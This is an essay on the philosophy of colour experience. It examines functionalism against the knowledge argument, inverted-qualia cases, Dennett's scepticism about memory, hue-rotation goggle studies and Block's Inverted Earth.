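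In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only from looking into their own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that constantly change, and a box might be empty. Wittgenstein concluded that if people still had a use for the word "beetle", they would not be using it to name the thing in the box. He was warning against the idea that a word like "pain" is a label that each person attaches to a private object. Gottlob Frege and Moritz Schlick held a related view, that it makes no sense to compare two people's colour qualities.

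The beetle example is a good argument that people can understand "blue sensation" without comparing qualities. It is a weaker argument that the phrase cannot *refer* to a quality. If every box did contain a beetle, "the kind of thing people have in their boxes" would refer to beetles even though nobody had checked. The community reading works the same way, and it would have a problem only if the qualities varied so much between people that blue things did not "normally" cause any one of them.

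The beetle also differs from a sensation because it affects nobody's behaviour. People would go on talking in the same way if their boxes were empty. Most people think the way the sky looks to them is part of why they call it beautiful. A functionalist will agree, and will say that a sensation has a place in the language because of what it does. So the beetle example counts against a quality that has no effects, but it leaves open whether felt qualities are like that.

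### Thinking about a quality without its name

The main evidence for a quality-based meaning comes from people who know the words but still seem to be missing something. In Nida-Rümelin's example, Marianna has always lived in a black-and-white house. She has heard that the sky is blue and leaves are green. Experimenters redecorate the house with walls and tables of every colour, but they don't tell her what the colours are called or let her see anything whose colour she already knows by name. They then show her a blue, a red, a green and a yellow slide, and ask which shows the colour that normally sighted people experience when they look at the sky. Marianna has heard how beautiful a summer sky is, so she chooses the red slide, which she finds especially beautiful.

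Marianna still believes what other people told her, and would say "the sky looks blue". But when she imagines how the sky looks to them, she imagines it red. Nida-Rümelin proposes that Marianna believes *non-phenomenally* that the sky appears blue to normal people and believes *phenomenally* that it appears red. Her non-phenomenal belief depends on her belonging to a community that uses the word "blue" in a certain way, while her phenomenal belief depends on her own colour experiences.

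This differs from an ordinary ambiguity like that of "bank". If someone says that a shopper thinks green tomatoes are unripe, nobody asks which kind of belief the speaker means, because in everyday life the two go together. Nida-Rümelin also denies that colour words have two corresponding senses outside reports of what people believe, think or hope. Her example is therefore better evidence for two ways of *thinking* about blue than for two dictionary meanings of "blue". It also doesn't prove that Marianna is thinking about a quality of experience. A representationalist, who holds that what an experience represents fixes its felt quality, could say that she is mistaken about the sky itself, since she thinks it has the colour of the red slide.

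Chalmers (2003) argues in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* for a concept that is directly about the quality, which he calls a *pure phenomenal concept*. Using it differs from merely pointing to an experience and thinking "this quality". He explains the difference with shapes. Jill tells Jack she will show him her favourite shape, then shows him a circle. Jack can think "Jill's favourite shape is this shape", where "this shape" could just as well have pointed to a square. He can also think "this shape is a circle", which is a substantial belief about the shape he is pointing to. He could think this even if he had never seen one before and had only just acquired the concept of a circle.

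Similarly, someone who sees blue for the first time can think "this quality, whatever it is, is the one that blue things cause". She can then think of it as the particular quality it is, which rules out its being the quality that lemons cause. Chalmers concedes that the pure concept is hard to put into words, because "blue experience" and "this experience" usually express other kinds of concept. He also assumes from the start that truths about experience do not follow, by reasoning alone, from physical and functional truths. An analytic functionalist rejects that assumption, so will want an independent reason to believe that anyone has such a concept.

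### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson offers such a reason in *The Qualia Problem* (1982). He first describes Fred, who can sort ripe tomatoes that look the same to everyone else into two groups, and can sort them into the same groups again after someone shuffles them. Fred says the two colours look as different to him as yellow and blue, and scientists find that his visual system separates two bands of wavelengths that other people's visual systems do not. Jackson argues that the scientists could learn all about Fred's brain and behaviour and still not know what his extra colour looks like.

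Jackson then makes the same point with ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about colour vision from black-and-white books and television. She knows exactly how light from the sky affects the retina and leads people to say "The sky is blue". Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, explicitly includes functional roles in her knowledge, and sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

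> 1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical facts about other people.
> 2. She does not yet know all the facts about them, since she learns more when she leaves the room.
> 3. So there are facts about other people that are not physical facts.

The gap in Mary's knowledge concerns other people's experiences. Before her release she had never had a colour experience, so she could not have missed any facts about her own. When she sees a ripe tomato, Jackson says, she realises that other people's experiences had always had a feature that her studies never revealed. He claims only that she did not know about this feature, not that she could not have imagined it.

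Jackson was arguing against physicalism, but a more modest version of his argument is about meaning. Suppose that "has a blue sensation" means "is in a state with role R", where R may include much more than signalling. Mary understands the words and knows who is in a state with role R, so she should have nothing left to learn about what a blue sensation is. Yet when she first sees the sky, it is natural for her to think "so *that* is what they have". If she has learned something, there is a concept of a blue sensation that no description of its role can define.

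This version needs fewer assumptions than Jackson's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists several that Jackson's requires. Two of the assumptions are that Mary gains new information rather than old information in a new form, and that if she could not deduce the truths about experience from the physical truths, the physical truths do not necessitate them. The argument about meaning needs neither, because even a new way of representing an old fact requires a new concept.

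It still does not count against the community or the representational reading, since Mary knew before her release that the sky gives people blue sensations in both senses. The new concept does not even require the public word. Papineau observes that if Mary saw a rose before anyone told her its colour, she could acquire a concept of that experience without knowing what people call it.

An analytic functionalist can also reply that a correct definition need not be obvious. Someone may know the axioms of geometry without having worked out every theorem, and Mary may not have worked out everything that follows from her knowledge. Jackson finds this very hard to believe, because Mary would not say on leaving the room that she could have worked out what seeing colour is like with a few more inferences. Most readers probably agree, but this is a judgement about an imaginary person who knows far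 more than anyone ever has.

Chalmers extends the story with Inverted Mary, who is physically and functionally just like Mary but whose red and green qualities are swapped, as are those of the people around her. When each woman sees her first tomato, Mary learns that tomatoes cause one quality and Inverted Mary learns that they cause the opposite one. If the case is conceivable, two people can be functionally alike but have different beliefs about experience. That would make it hard to combine a non-functional concept of felt quality with a functional analysis of every belief.

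### A new ability or a new concept

Lewis (1983) denied that Mary gains any information. *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* discusses someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread. No lesson in physics or physiology will teach him what it is like, but Lewis thinks he lacks only a set of abilities. He cannot recognise the taste, imagine it, or predict by imagining it whether he would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Tasting the spread gives him these abilities without ruling out any possibility about how the world is.

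To show how this could happen, Lewis imagines a machine with two faculties. One is a data bank that stores what people tell the machine and reasons with it. The other makes a template of any pattern the machine is shown and uses it to recognise the pattern later. The machine need not be able to make a template from a description in its data bank. When it first encounters a pattern already fully described there, it gains an ability but no information. If Mary is like this machine, the functional definition leaves nothing out, and we can't infer anything about meaning from her surprise.

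Jackson accepts that Mary gains abilities but doubts that they are all she gains. Suppose she remembers a lecture on scepticism about other minds and starts to wonder whether other people's experiences are really like hers. She seems to be wondering about a fact, not about her abilities, which stay the same throughout. Lewis has to say that no question remains open once she knows that other people are in the same functional and physical states as she is, which someone in her position would find hard to accept.

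The *Qualia* article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another objection. Someone looking at a rose of a very specific shade, red-17, knows at that moment what it is like to see it. But human memory for colour is too coarse for her to recognise the shade afterwards, tell it reliably from red-18, or imagine it exactly. So she has the knowledge without the lasting abilities that Lewis identifies it with. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues that these abilities depend on knowing what an experience is like, and so can't be what that knowledge consists in.

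Some criticisms rely on a broader notion of information than Lewis's. Stoljar, in *Lewis on materialism and experience*, considers the objection that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of factual knowledge. But Lewis used "information" for whatever eliminates open possibilities. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, thinks that most writers have misread Lewis as ruling out factual knowledge of every kind. On a more generous reading, Lewis could allow that Mary learns an old fact in a new way, which brings him close to the other main reply.

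That reply accepts that Mary makes a discovery, and explains it by her new concept. A person can know that Cicero was an orator and later discover that Tully was, although both names refer to the same man. Mary likewise knew about the blue sensation as a state with a certain role, and now also knows about it as the state with *this* quality. According to Livingston's *Phenomenal Concepts and the Problem of Acquaintance*, defenders of this reply say that we usually think of our experiences through phenomenal concepts, and so overlook the possibility that concepts of functionally described brain states refer to the same things. On their view, their opponents mistake a gap between two sets of concepts for a gap in the world.

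In Lewis's machine, the data bank may contain a description of a pattern and the recogniser a template of the same pattern. The machine could be unable to tell, just by consulting them, that they match. That would not show that there were two patterns. Likewise, the lack of any route from "state with role R" to "this quality" does not show that there are two properties.

Critics reply that a phenomenal concept is not just another name like "Tully". Nida-Rümelin (2002) argues that phenomenal blueness is not a physical property. On her account, some physical concept could capture the nature of any physical property, but only a pure phenomenal concept can capture the nature of phenomenal blueness, and no pure phenomenal concept is a physical one. By "capture" she means more than "refer to". Someone can have the concept of water without knowing that water is H2O, because what the concept refers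 to depends on facts about the world that they may not know. The pure concept of phenomenal blueness is supposed to pick out the same quality whatever such facts turn out to be, so there is no hidden nature for science to discover.

The argument is valid, so a physicalist has to reject a premise, most likely the one about what a phenomenal concept can capture. Someone can recognise a quality immediately, without relying on any description of it, and still know very little about what it consists in. The critics believe that in this one case recognising a quality reveals its whole nature. That is a substantial claim about self-knowledge, and Mary's surprise alone does not establish it. Physicalists still have to explain how phenomenal concepts work, since they have several competing theories and no agreement on which is right.

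### Functionalism without the definition

A functionalist can therefore give up the claim that "blue sensation" *means* "state that signals blue" and still hold that a blue sensation *is* a functional state. Putnam's original hypothesis about pain was already a claim about what pain is, not about what the word means. The functionalist can accept that people pick out the quality in their own experience, and then argue that what they pick out is a state with a certain role. Her evidence would be that the state occurs when people report the quality, and that identifying the two explains why people remember the quality, compare it with other colours and talk about it as they do.

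Jackson's later work suggests another option. After becoming a physicalist, he compared qualia to motion in *Postscript on Qualia*. If objects have some intrinsic property that explains why they are in different places at different times, and that does everything else we expect of motion, motion is that property. If they don't, motion is just being in different places at different times. A functionalist could say the same about blue sensations. The phrase may allow for an intrinsic quality distinct from any role, but if no such quality exists, having a blue sensation is just being in a state with the right role.

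Either way, she can no longer dismiss Nora's story as a misuse of words, as she could if a blue sensation were by definition whatever signals blue. Once she admits that the story makes sense, she has to argue that it is still impossible for anyone whose state plays the whole role, much as a chemist would argue that nothing could be water without being H2O.

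## What does it show if the felt quality changes while the signal stays the same?

Nora has had inverted colours all her life, so unlike someone whose colours changed overnight, she has no earlier experiences to compare them with. Wittgenstein imagined such a change in notes published in 1968, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its article on inverted qualia. A man says he can't understand it, but today he sees everything red as blue and everything blue as red. He says the glowing coal looks cold and the clear sky looks warm. Wittgenstein thought we would be inclined to believe him, since the man has always used the words "red" and "blue" as we do.

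### An overnight change

Suppose that Owen has normal colour vision on Monday. On Tuesday he looks out of the window, and the clear sky looks to him the way lemons did the day before. Nobody else sees anything odd, and he soon works out that the things that now look yellow to him are the blue ones. His case suggests an argument against the signalling account:

On both Monday and Tuesday, the sky puts Owen in a state that signals blue, but Tuesday's state has a different felt quality from Monday's. If the felt quality of a state consisted in what the state signals, two states that signalled the same thing would have the same felt quality. So the felt quality of a state does not consist in what it signals.

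The conclusion follows from the premises, and it doesn't matter that Owen is imaginary, since a possible case is enough.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what happened to Owen overnight. Perhaps someone crossed the pathways that carry colour information from his eyes, so that the sky now causes the brain state lemons used to cause. Call this state Y, and the state the sky used to cause B. If functions come from natural selection, as Dretske thought, Y still has the function of signalling yellow, and on Tuesday it signals yellow falsely. A follower of Dretske can therefore reject the first premise and explain why the sky looks yellow to Owen.

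Someone who thinks a state's function depends on what it does for the system now can't give that reply. After a few weeks, Owen relies on Y to find his blue mug and check whether the sky is clear. By then Y meets every condition for being a blue sensation, yet Owen says the sky still looks the way lemons used to look.

Another version of the story causes trouble for Dretske. Suppose nobody touched the pathways. The sky still causes B, which has the same evolutionary history as before, but something has altered B so that it feels the way Y used to feel. The signal is now the same on any version of the account. A defender can deny that B could change in this way, but the account gives her no reason to. Its conditions don't involve B's other effects or its physical make-up, so both can vary while the signal stays the same.

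### Surprise, memory and comparison

The bare signalling account is the simplest form of functionalism, but most functionalists think a sensation's total role matters. Owen's sensation of the sky has a different total role on Tuesday, because it surprises him, doesn't match his memories of other skies, and brings the word "yellow" to mind before he corrects himself. In Wittgenstein's example the coal even looks cold, so the man's emotional associations have changed along with the colours. A functionalist who uses the total role can therefore accept that the sky looks different to Owen.

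A critic may object that this gets the explanation backwards, since Owen is surprised *because* the sky looks different. The functionalist can reply by identifying the new quality with a large set of dispositions instead of with his surprise. These include dispositions to find the sky similar to certain remembered objects and to fall into a certain mood when he sees it. Owen has them as soon as he wakes up, even if he is too sleepy to notice anything, and they explain why he is surprised when he does notice.

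An overnight change therefore doesn't refute total-role functionalism. To refute it, a critic has to describe a case in which the total role returns to normal but the felt quality doesn't.

### Four steps to an inversion that nobody can detect

Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block tried to reach such a case gradually. Shoemaker argued that if a person's colour experience can differ from other people's at some point in his life, it should be possible for it to differ throughout his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this kind of argument in four steps, which in Owen's case are:

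> 1. *Sudden inversion.* Owen's colour qualities could swap overnight.
> 2. *Relearning.* If so, he could then learn to apply colour words as other people do, while still remembering that the sky used to look different.
> 3. *Forgetting.* If so, he could then lose his memories of how things used to look, so that he behaves exactly as he would have with amnesia but no inversion.
> 4. *Inversion from birth.* If so, someone could have inverted colours from birth and behave exactly like everyone else.

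Nora would be an example of the last step. The table shows what changes in Owen at each stage, assuming someone crossed the pathways from his eyes.

| Stage | State the sky causes | Word that comes to mind | Comparison with his memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | B | "Blue" | Matches |
| Tuesday | Y | "Yellow" | Differs |
| After relearning | Y | "Blue" | Differs |
| After forgetting | Y | "Blue" | Nothing to compare |

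Wittgenstein seems to have accepted the first step and rejected the last, perhaps because he doubted that an undetectable difference between two people made sense. Someone who follows Frege and Schlick could accept everything the argument claims about Owen and still refuse to compare his qualities with anyone else's. The arrangement of colours also poses a problem for the forgetting step. Dark yellow looks brown, for example, while dark blue still looks blue, so swapping the two hues might change Owen's behaviour in ways that no amnesia would remove.

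Even if all four steps succeed, they show only that people who *behave* alike could have different colour qualities. A functionalist can reply that something inside Nora works differently. A critic could use the table to answer this. By the end, Y has taken over the causes and effects that B would have had in a man who simply lost his memory. If these include the internal causes and effects, the role is the same and only its occupant, or realizer, has changed. If Y also keeps its old felt quality, that quality depends on something besides the role.

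So the functionalist has to say that the blue quality comes back at some point between the second row and the last. It is unlikely to come back when Owen forgets. Suppose he is looking at the sky when the amnesia strikes, and the sky has looked lemon-coloured to him until then. Losing his memories of Monday's sky would not normally change how today's sky looks. More plausibly, the quality returns gradually while he relearns the words and acquires new associations. But then, if his reports are accurate, he should begin to say that the sky looks as it used to, and the argument assumes that he keeps saying it doesn't. How far we can rely on that assumption depends on whether Owen can be trusted about how the sky used to look.

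### The neurosurgical prank

*Quining Qualia* (Dennett, 1988) argues that he cannot. It first considers two people and a machine that feeds one person's visual experience into the other's brain. With his eyes closed, the second person reports everything the first is looking at, but he is amazed to find that the sky is yellow and the grass is red. This seems to prove that their colour qualities differ. Then a technician reinserts the machine's plug upside down, and the second person reports a blue sky and green grass. The only way to decide which way up the plug should go is to choose the way that makes the two people's reports agree, so the machine can't be used to find out whether their qualities agree.

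Philosophers hoped to avoid this difficulty by putting the comparison inside one head. In Dennett's version, someone wakes up to find that the grass has turned red and the sky yellow, and discovers that malicious neurosurgeons have been at work on him. It seems obvious that they have inverted his colour qualities. Dennett points out that they could have done either of two things:

- They could have inverted an early pathway, such as one in the optic nerve, so that everything further along has the opposite of its normal value. By the critic's own assumptions, this inverts the victim's colour qualities.
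- They could have left that pathway alone and inverted the links to memory that he uses, perhaps unconsciously, to compare today's colours with earlier ones. This leaves his colour qualities as they were, but he reacts as if they had changed.

Either operation would astonish the victim in the same way, and he could not tell from his experience which one he had undergone. Dennett concludes that memory is like the cable between the two people, because a comparison of experiences at different times is only as reliable as the memory that connects them.

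This weakens the evidence for the first step without showing that the step is false. The critic needs it to be *possible* for the sky to look different while the signal stays the same, and Dennett's first operation is meant to be such a case. Dennett denies only that the victim's amazement proves the case is real. Examining the victim's brain could also reveal whether the surgeons had tampered with the optic nerve or with the links to memory.

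### Chase and Sanborn

Memory can also go wrong without surgery. Dennett's best-known example involves two coffee tasters, Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn, whose job is to keep the taste of Maxwell House coffee constant. Both loved the coffee when they joined the company, and after six years neither likes it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as ever, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed and he would still love the old taste, but the coffee no longer tastes that way to him. He thinks something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of his perceptual machinery.

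Each of them may be wrong. The taste may have changed for Chase too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn's standard for good coffee may have risen, and he may now remember the old coffee as better than it was, much as someone who goes back to his old classroom may find the desks much smaller than he remembers. Or both the taste and the standards may have changed a little for each man.

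Tests could provide some evidence. If Chase can't recognise a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after he first sipped it, we have little reason to trust his claim to remember a taste for six years. If physiologists find damage close to Sanborn's taste buds, his story becomes more likely. But a test of behaviour measures the combined result of how the coffee tastes and how the man responds to the taste. Dennett thinks that when the changes in taste and response are both small, such tests can't separate them, and the man can't either, because his opinion also results from both.

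Chase's wife disagrees, telling him, "Once you add the dislike you change the experience!" If she is right, the drinker's response is part of how coffee tastes, and Chase's claim that he dislikes the very same taste makes no sense. Dennett thinks people have no settled opinion on this. He imagines being offered a pill that would make him like cauliflower without changing its taste at all, and he isn't sure whether that is a contradiction.

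If a person's reactions help to make up the felt quality, restoring all of Owen's reactions to the sky would restore at least part of that quality. This is roughly what total-role functionalists believe. If reactions don't help to make it up, the quality might remain changed even then, but Owen would be no more able than Chase to know whether it had.

### Once everything works as before

Dennett imagines that surgeons cross the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. Chase gradually adapts, until he calls sugar sweet again, no longer wants gravy on his ice cream and passes every test as he did before the operation. Dennett offers two possible explanations. In the first, sugar still produces a salty taste, but Chase's memories of earlier tastes have shifted to match, so he notices nothing odd. In the second, the adjustment happens before the taste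 arises, so sugar produces its original taste again.

Suppose physiologists have traced every connection and found that the adjustment lies in the process that compares new tastes with memories. They would still have to decide whether the taste arises before or after this process. Dennett argues that nothing in the physiology would settle this, and asking Chase wouldn't help, because he would give the same answers either way.

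Owen's case leads to the same impasse. Once his total role has returned to normal, he won't say that the sky looks yellow, hesitate over what to call its colour, or find it strangely warm. A brain scan could show that the sky was causing Y and not B, but this would confirm only that Y no longer has its usual role in him. Before the change, Y signalled yellow, and people in that state reported a yellow quality. That evidence can't settle whether the quality goes with the state or with the role, because the two had always occurred together until Owen's case.

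A functionalist who appeals to a sensation's total role faces the difficulty of saying which parts of that role matter most. Dennett describes a patient, reported by Geschwind and Fusillo in 1966, who could match and sort the colours he saw without error. He could also say what colour a named object usually has. Yet he could not name the colours he was looking at, and he was unaware that anything was wrong. One person might judge his colour experience by his sorting, and another by what he said about it. Dennett concludes that any single effect of a sensation can fail while others survive, and that we can't tell by intuition which effects the felt quality requires. He is arguing against believers in qualia, but his conclusion also challenges any functionalist who wants to say exactly when two experiences feel the same.

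### Does Dennett infer too much?

An obvious objection is that Dennett draws a conclusion about what is true of felt quality from what people can know about it. Nobody will ever find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died, but he had a definite number. Likewise, sugar may taste one way or the other to Chase after his recovery even if nobody can discover which. Dennett invites this objection by describing his result as an intensification of the "verificationist" argument against qualia, since verificationists held that a claim is meaningless if no observation could count for or against it.

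Dennett imagines someone telling him that there must be a right answer in principle, and he asks why. People who wear spectacles that turn everything upside down adapt within days and move about remarkably well. One could ask whether they have turned their visual field the right way up again or turned the rest of their mind upside down to match it. Dennett thinks only a naive theory of vision would require an answer, since a visual field isn't the right way up independently of how its owner is disposed to react to it. He suspects the same is true of felt qualities. Nobody has explained what would make one story about Chase true, whereas we know what would make one number correct in Caesar's case.

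That is a better argument than simple verificationism, but it depends on the comparison with upside-down vision. "Up" is plausibly a matter of how the things we see relate to our bodies and movements. The blueness of the sky is much less obviously a matter of how Owen is disposed to act, and someone who believes in intrinsic colour qualities will deny that it is. Dennett has shown that a feature of experience can seem intrinsic when it isn't, but he needs further reasons to conclude that colour is such a feature.

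Dennett's argument targets a view of qualia that many critics of functionalism don't have to defend. He defines qualia as directly apprehensible, so if Chase needs a laboratory to find out whether his have changed, they don't meet the definition. But someone who believes in felt quality only in the modest sense can accept that people make mistakes about it, especially when they compare experiences years apart.

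Doubts about memory can also go too far. A surgeon who could rearrange Owen's memories of colour could presumably rearrange his memories of his kitchen, but we don't conclude that nobody knows where their kitchen table used to stand. If Owen has no reason to suspect tampering, and his memory is reliable in other matters, his report is evidence that the sky looks different. Dennett can answer that Chase and Sanborn could be mistaken without any surgeon. Slow changes over six years do support his case well, but a vivid change between Monday and Tuesday supports it less. He also concedes that tests can support Chase's story or Sanborn's when only one thing has changed a great deal, so unclear cases in between don't abolish the distinction between the two stories.

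None of this establishes what happens to the quality after a full recovery. The replies defend the possibility that it remains changed, which is all that Block and Shoemaker claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block thinks that the criticisms of the relearning and forgetting steps can be defeated on their own terms, but he designed another thought experiment, Inverted Earth, partly to avoid them. The debate has continued, and the encyclopedia's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* list replies in Wittgenstein's spirit by Canfield in 2009 and Brenner in 2015. The functionalist's position is weaker than Dennett's rhetoric suggests, because she has to hold that a changed quality is *impossible* once the total role is restored, and our inability to detect a change doesn't establish that.

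### Wearing other colours

Colour experience can change suddenly. Dennett quotes a case that Damasio and colleagues published in 1980, about a woman who woke one morning in November 1977 to find that colours looked "drained out" and "not true". She had to ask her husband what to wear, which suggests that her brain was also giving her less information about colour, so hers isn't a case of a changed quality with an unchanged signal. To get closer to such a case, researchers have altered the light that reaches people's eyes and waited to see whether colours look normal again.

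People partly adapt to a simple tint. *Visual mode switching learned through repeated adaptation to color* describes an experiment in which eleven people wore red glasses for a total of five hours a day over five days. The redness faded as they wore the glasses, and by the later days the world looked less red from the moment they put them on. Ivo Kohler had one observer wear spectacles tinted blue on the left and yellow on the right for two months. *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision* reports that colours at first changed whenever the observer's eyes moved from one side to the other. After ten days this effect was much weaker, although colours still changed when the observer turned their head and kept their eyes fixed.

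A tint pushes every colour in the same direction, so the visual system can compensate by responding less to the excess. This doesn't work when hues are exchanged for one another, because no overall reduction in redness or blueness would put them back. In *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum*, Grush, Jaswal and colleagues (2015) tested such an exchange with a video camera and goggles mounted on a bicycle helmet. A laptop turned every hue in the camera's picture by 120 degrees around the colour circle before sending the picture to the goggles, so red things looked blue, blue things looked green and green things looked red.

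The only two participants, Rick Grush and Justin Knoepfler, were members of the research team. Grush wore the equipment for several sessions of a few hours each day for a week. Knoepfler wore it continuously for six days, slept in a blindfold and showered in the dark with his eyes closed.

Colour constancy, the tendency of objects to keep their apparent colour when the light changes, recovered first. When Grush first put on the goggles, switching on his office lights changed the hue of everything in the room, and a wooden block seemed to change colour as he turned it. These effects disappeared after a few days. Knoepfler's constancy returned after a day or two. When he finally took the goggles off, he had lost constancy for normal colours, and he spent several minutes switching a light on and off to watch the room change. His normal constancy came back within hours. Grush, who had alternated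 between the two kinds of vision, never lost his.

The hues did not return to normal. Both men reported that stop signs still looked blue, the sky green and broccoli red at the end. They learned to pick up a green block on request even though it looked red, but doing so still felt like a quick translation. The team also gave Knoepfler a Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring what the word means. If the new meanings had become automatic, the pattern of interference between word and colour should have changed. The team found no significant effect in either direction.

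Some of the men's other reactions to colour did begin to shift. Before the rotation, Knoepfler showed a known effect of memory on colour. When he was asked to adjust a picture of a familiar object until it looked grey, he added a little of the colour opposite to the object's usual one, as if to cancel a tint he expected to see. The average amount fell from 3.5 per cent saturation to 0.5 per cent by the end. It fell even for things he had not seen through the goggles, such as fire engines. His old expectations may simply have weakened, or new ones may have started to replace them. His results for broccoli slightly favour the second explanation, though they did not fit the usual pattern even before the rotation.

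The men also rated photographs of food and of women for how appealing they looked. The table gives their average ratings in standard deviations above or below the starting average, with the pictures grouped by how highly each man had rated them at first.

| Pictures | Before rotation | Start of rotation | End of rotation | Normal colours again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing food | 1.06 | −2.06 | −0.41 | 0.60 |
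| Unappealing food | −1.23 | −2.12 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Higher-rated women | 1.07 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Lower-rated women | −1.49 | −1.30 | −1.44 | −1.50 |

Appealing food lost all its appeal when the colours rotated, but had regained about half of it by the end. Ratings of women's attractiveness changed much less, perhaps because this depends more on shape than on colour.

Late in the six days, Knoepfler twice panicked because everything suddenly looked normal and he thought the equipment had stopped rotating the colours. Each time he looked at his hand, saw that it was purplish and realised that the goggles were still working. He described the experience as the loss of a "this is weird" signal. Colours could now seem normal to him while their hues were still rotated, and he had to think to notice the difference. This is a small step from relearning towards forgetting, although Knoepfler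 still remembered how hands used to look.

Grush and colleagues treat their study as a pilot because it had only two participants, who both knew what the experiment was about. Nobody seems to have repeated the six-day experiment on a larger scale, but better equipment has made shorter studies easier. In *An investigation of perceptual experience in hue-rotated Altered Reality*, Konakanchi, Bosten and colleagues (2025) had people go about ordinary activities for four hours in a headset that rotated hues by 120 or 240 degrees. Before and afterwards, participants set a light to pure yellow or pure blue without the headset. In one of the two experiments they also sorted coloured chips under different lights. Neither task revealed any adaptation, though participants described confusion in recognising objects, disgust at oddly coloured food and a sense that the world was not quite real.

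The researchers published these results as a conference abstract without reporting the number of participants, and four hours is much less than six days. Their tests looked for after-effects on normal vision, so the results don't contradict the return of constancy that Grush and Knoepfler noticed while wearing the goggles. Both studies still suggest that hue is harder to relearn than constancy.

This is awkward for Alva Noë's *enactive* theory, which explains perception by a person's practical knowledge of how sensations change as she moves and as conditions change. On this theory, seeing red consists in mastering the pattern of changes that red surfaces display, and they display it whether or not someone is wearing goggles. Once the men had learned the pattern in its new form, tomatoes should have looked red again. The men regained constancy, as the theory predicts, but tomatoes still didn't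 look red to them. A defender can reply that six days was too short or that the video picture distorted the patterns, but other kinds of visual adaptation take less time, and the picture was good enough for constancy to return.

Whether the results count against the signalling account depends on where a signal gets its function. By the end of the week, tomatoes reliably caused the state that blue things used to cause, and the men used that state to pick out red objects. If present use makes it a signal of red, its felt quality differed from that of their earlier signal of red, as in Owen's case. Dretske's version survives, and even predicts that tomatoes would go on looking blue, because evolution gave the state the function of signalling blue and six days in goggles would not change that.

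The experiment doesn't refute total-role functionalism either. The men were still translating colour words, their appetites had only partly recovered and they remembered that tomatoes used to look different, so the total role was far from restored. A longer experiment might restore more of it and show which abilities can return without the old hue, as constancy did. But it couldn't show the whole role restored while the quality stays changed, which is what the critic needs. As long as a participant says that tomatoes still look blue, his total role differs from a normal person's because his reports and memories do. If he eventually says that they look red again, either the red quality has returned or he has forgotten what it was like.

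## What if the signal changes while the felt quality stays the same?

Owen's colours changed while the world stayed the same, so any argument about him depends on how well he remembers Monday's sky. In *Inverted Earth*, Block (1990) describes a person who has no such change to remember. He imagines the world and her eyes changing together, so that a brain state comes to signal a different colour but feels the same as before.

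### Fifty years under a yellow sky

On Inverted Earth, everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth. The sky is yellow, grass is red and fire hydrants are green, though snow is still white and coal still black. The inhabitants' language sounds like English but has the colour words swapped. "Blue" means yellow, so they are right to call their sky "blue".

One night, mad scientists knock out a fifteen-year-old girl on Earth. They put lenses in her eyes that turn every colour into its complement, and change her body's pigments so that it will still look normal to her. Then they take her to Inverted Earth, where she replaces a counterpart whose life has matched hers in everything but the colours of things. In the morning she looks up at a yellow sky. Because of the lenses, her retinas receive the same light as they did under the blue sky at home, so the sky looks the same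 to her. She says it is blue, and her new neighbours agree.

On that first morning she is mistaken, because by "blue" she means blue. But Block thinks that her words and beliefs gradually come to be about the local colours. In an analogy he borrows from Martin Davies, the girl can recognise Margaret Thatcher and meets Thatcher's double on the new planet. At first her thought "That's Margaret Thatcher" is false, but after many years of dealing only with the double, the same thought is about the double and is true. Likewise, after fifty years she uses "blue" to mean yellow, as everyone around her does, and she correctly believes that the sky is yellow. Block argues that her visual state also comes to be about yellow, since yellow things now normally cause it and it leads her to believe that something yellow is there.

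| What she is looking at | Its colour | What her state signals, according to Block | Felt quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sky on Earth | Blue | Blue | The one that went with blue |
| A lemon on Earth | Yellow | Yellow | The one that went with yellow |
| The sky on Inverted Earth, first morning | Yellow | Blue, wrongly | The one that went with blue |
| The sky on Inverted Earth, fifty years later | Yellow | Yellow | The one that went with blue |

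The sky of her childhood and the sky of her old age give her the same felt quality, but her state signals blue in the first case and yellow in the second. So having that quality can't be the same thing as signalling blue. Macpherson (2005), in *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism*, also compares the sky fifty years later with the lemon on Earth. Both put her in a state that signals yellow, yet they look quite different to her. This contradicts even a cautious representationalism, which claims only that experiences with the same content (experiences that represent the same thing) must feel the same.

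Because the traveller notices no change, Block thinks the felt quality stays the same. Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, stresses that this argument assumes a person would notice if all her colours swapped, not that felt quality depends only on the brain. If someone told the traveller what had happened, she could not say when it had happened.

Human colours may not be symmetrical enough for the lenses and the planet to cancel out perfectly. Block answers that there could be people very like us whose colours are symmetrical enough, and that a functionalist can hardly say that our experiences are functional states but theirs are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this answer makes the argument depend on imaginary people, and that other imaginary cases, such as a functional duplicate with no experience at all, might then refute functionalism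 more simply.

### Why her surroundings matter

The main premise is *externalism about content*, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, so two people who are exactly alike inside can be thinking about different things. Putnam's 1975 example is Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. When someone on Earth says "water", she means H2O, while her double on Twin Earth means XYZ, even if neither knows any chemistry. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that the linguistic community matters too, because people rely on those around them for the meanings of many words.

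Someone might doubt that a kidnapped girl who thinks she is still at home could defer to how strangers use words. Bartlett notes that Block changed the story in 1996 to answer this objection. In the new version, the girl knows where she is and decides to speak as the locals do.

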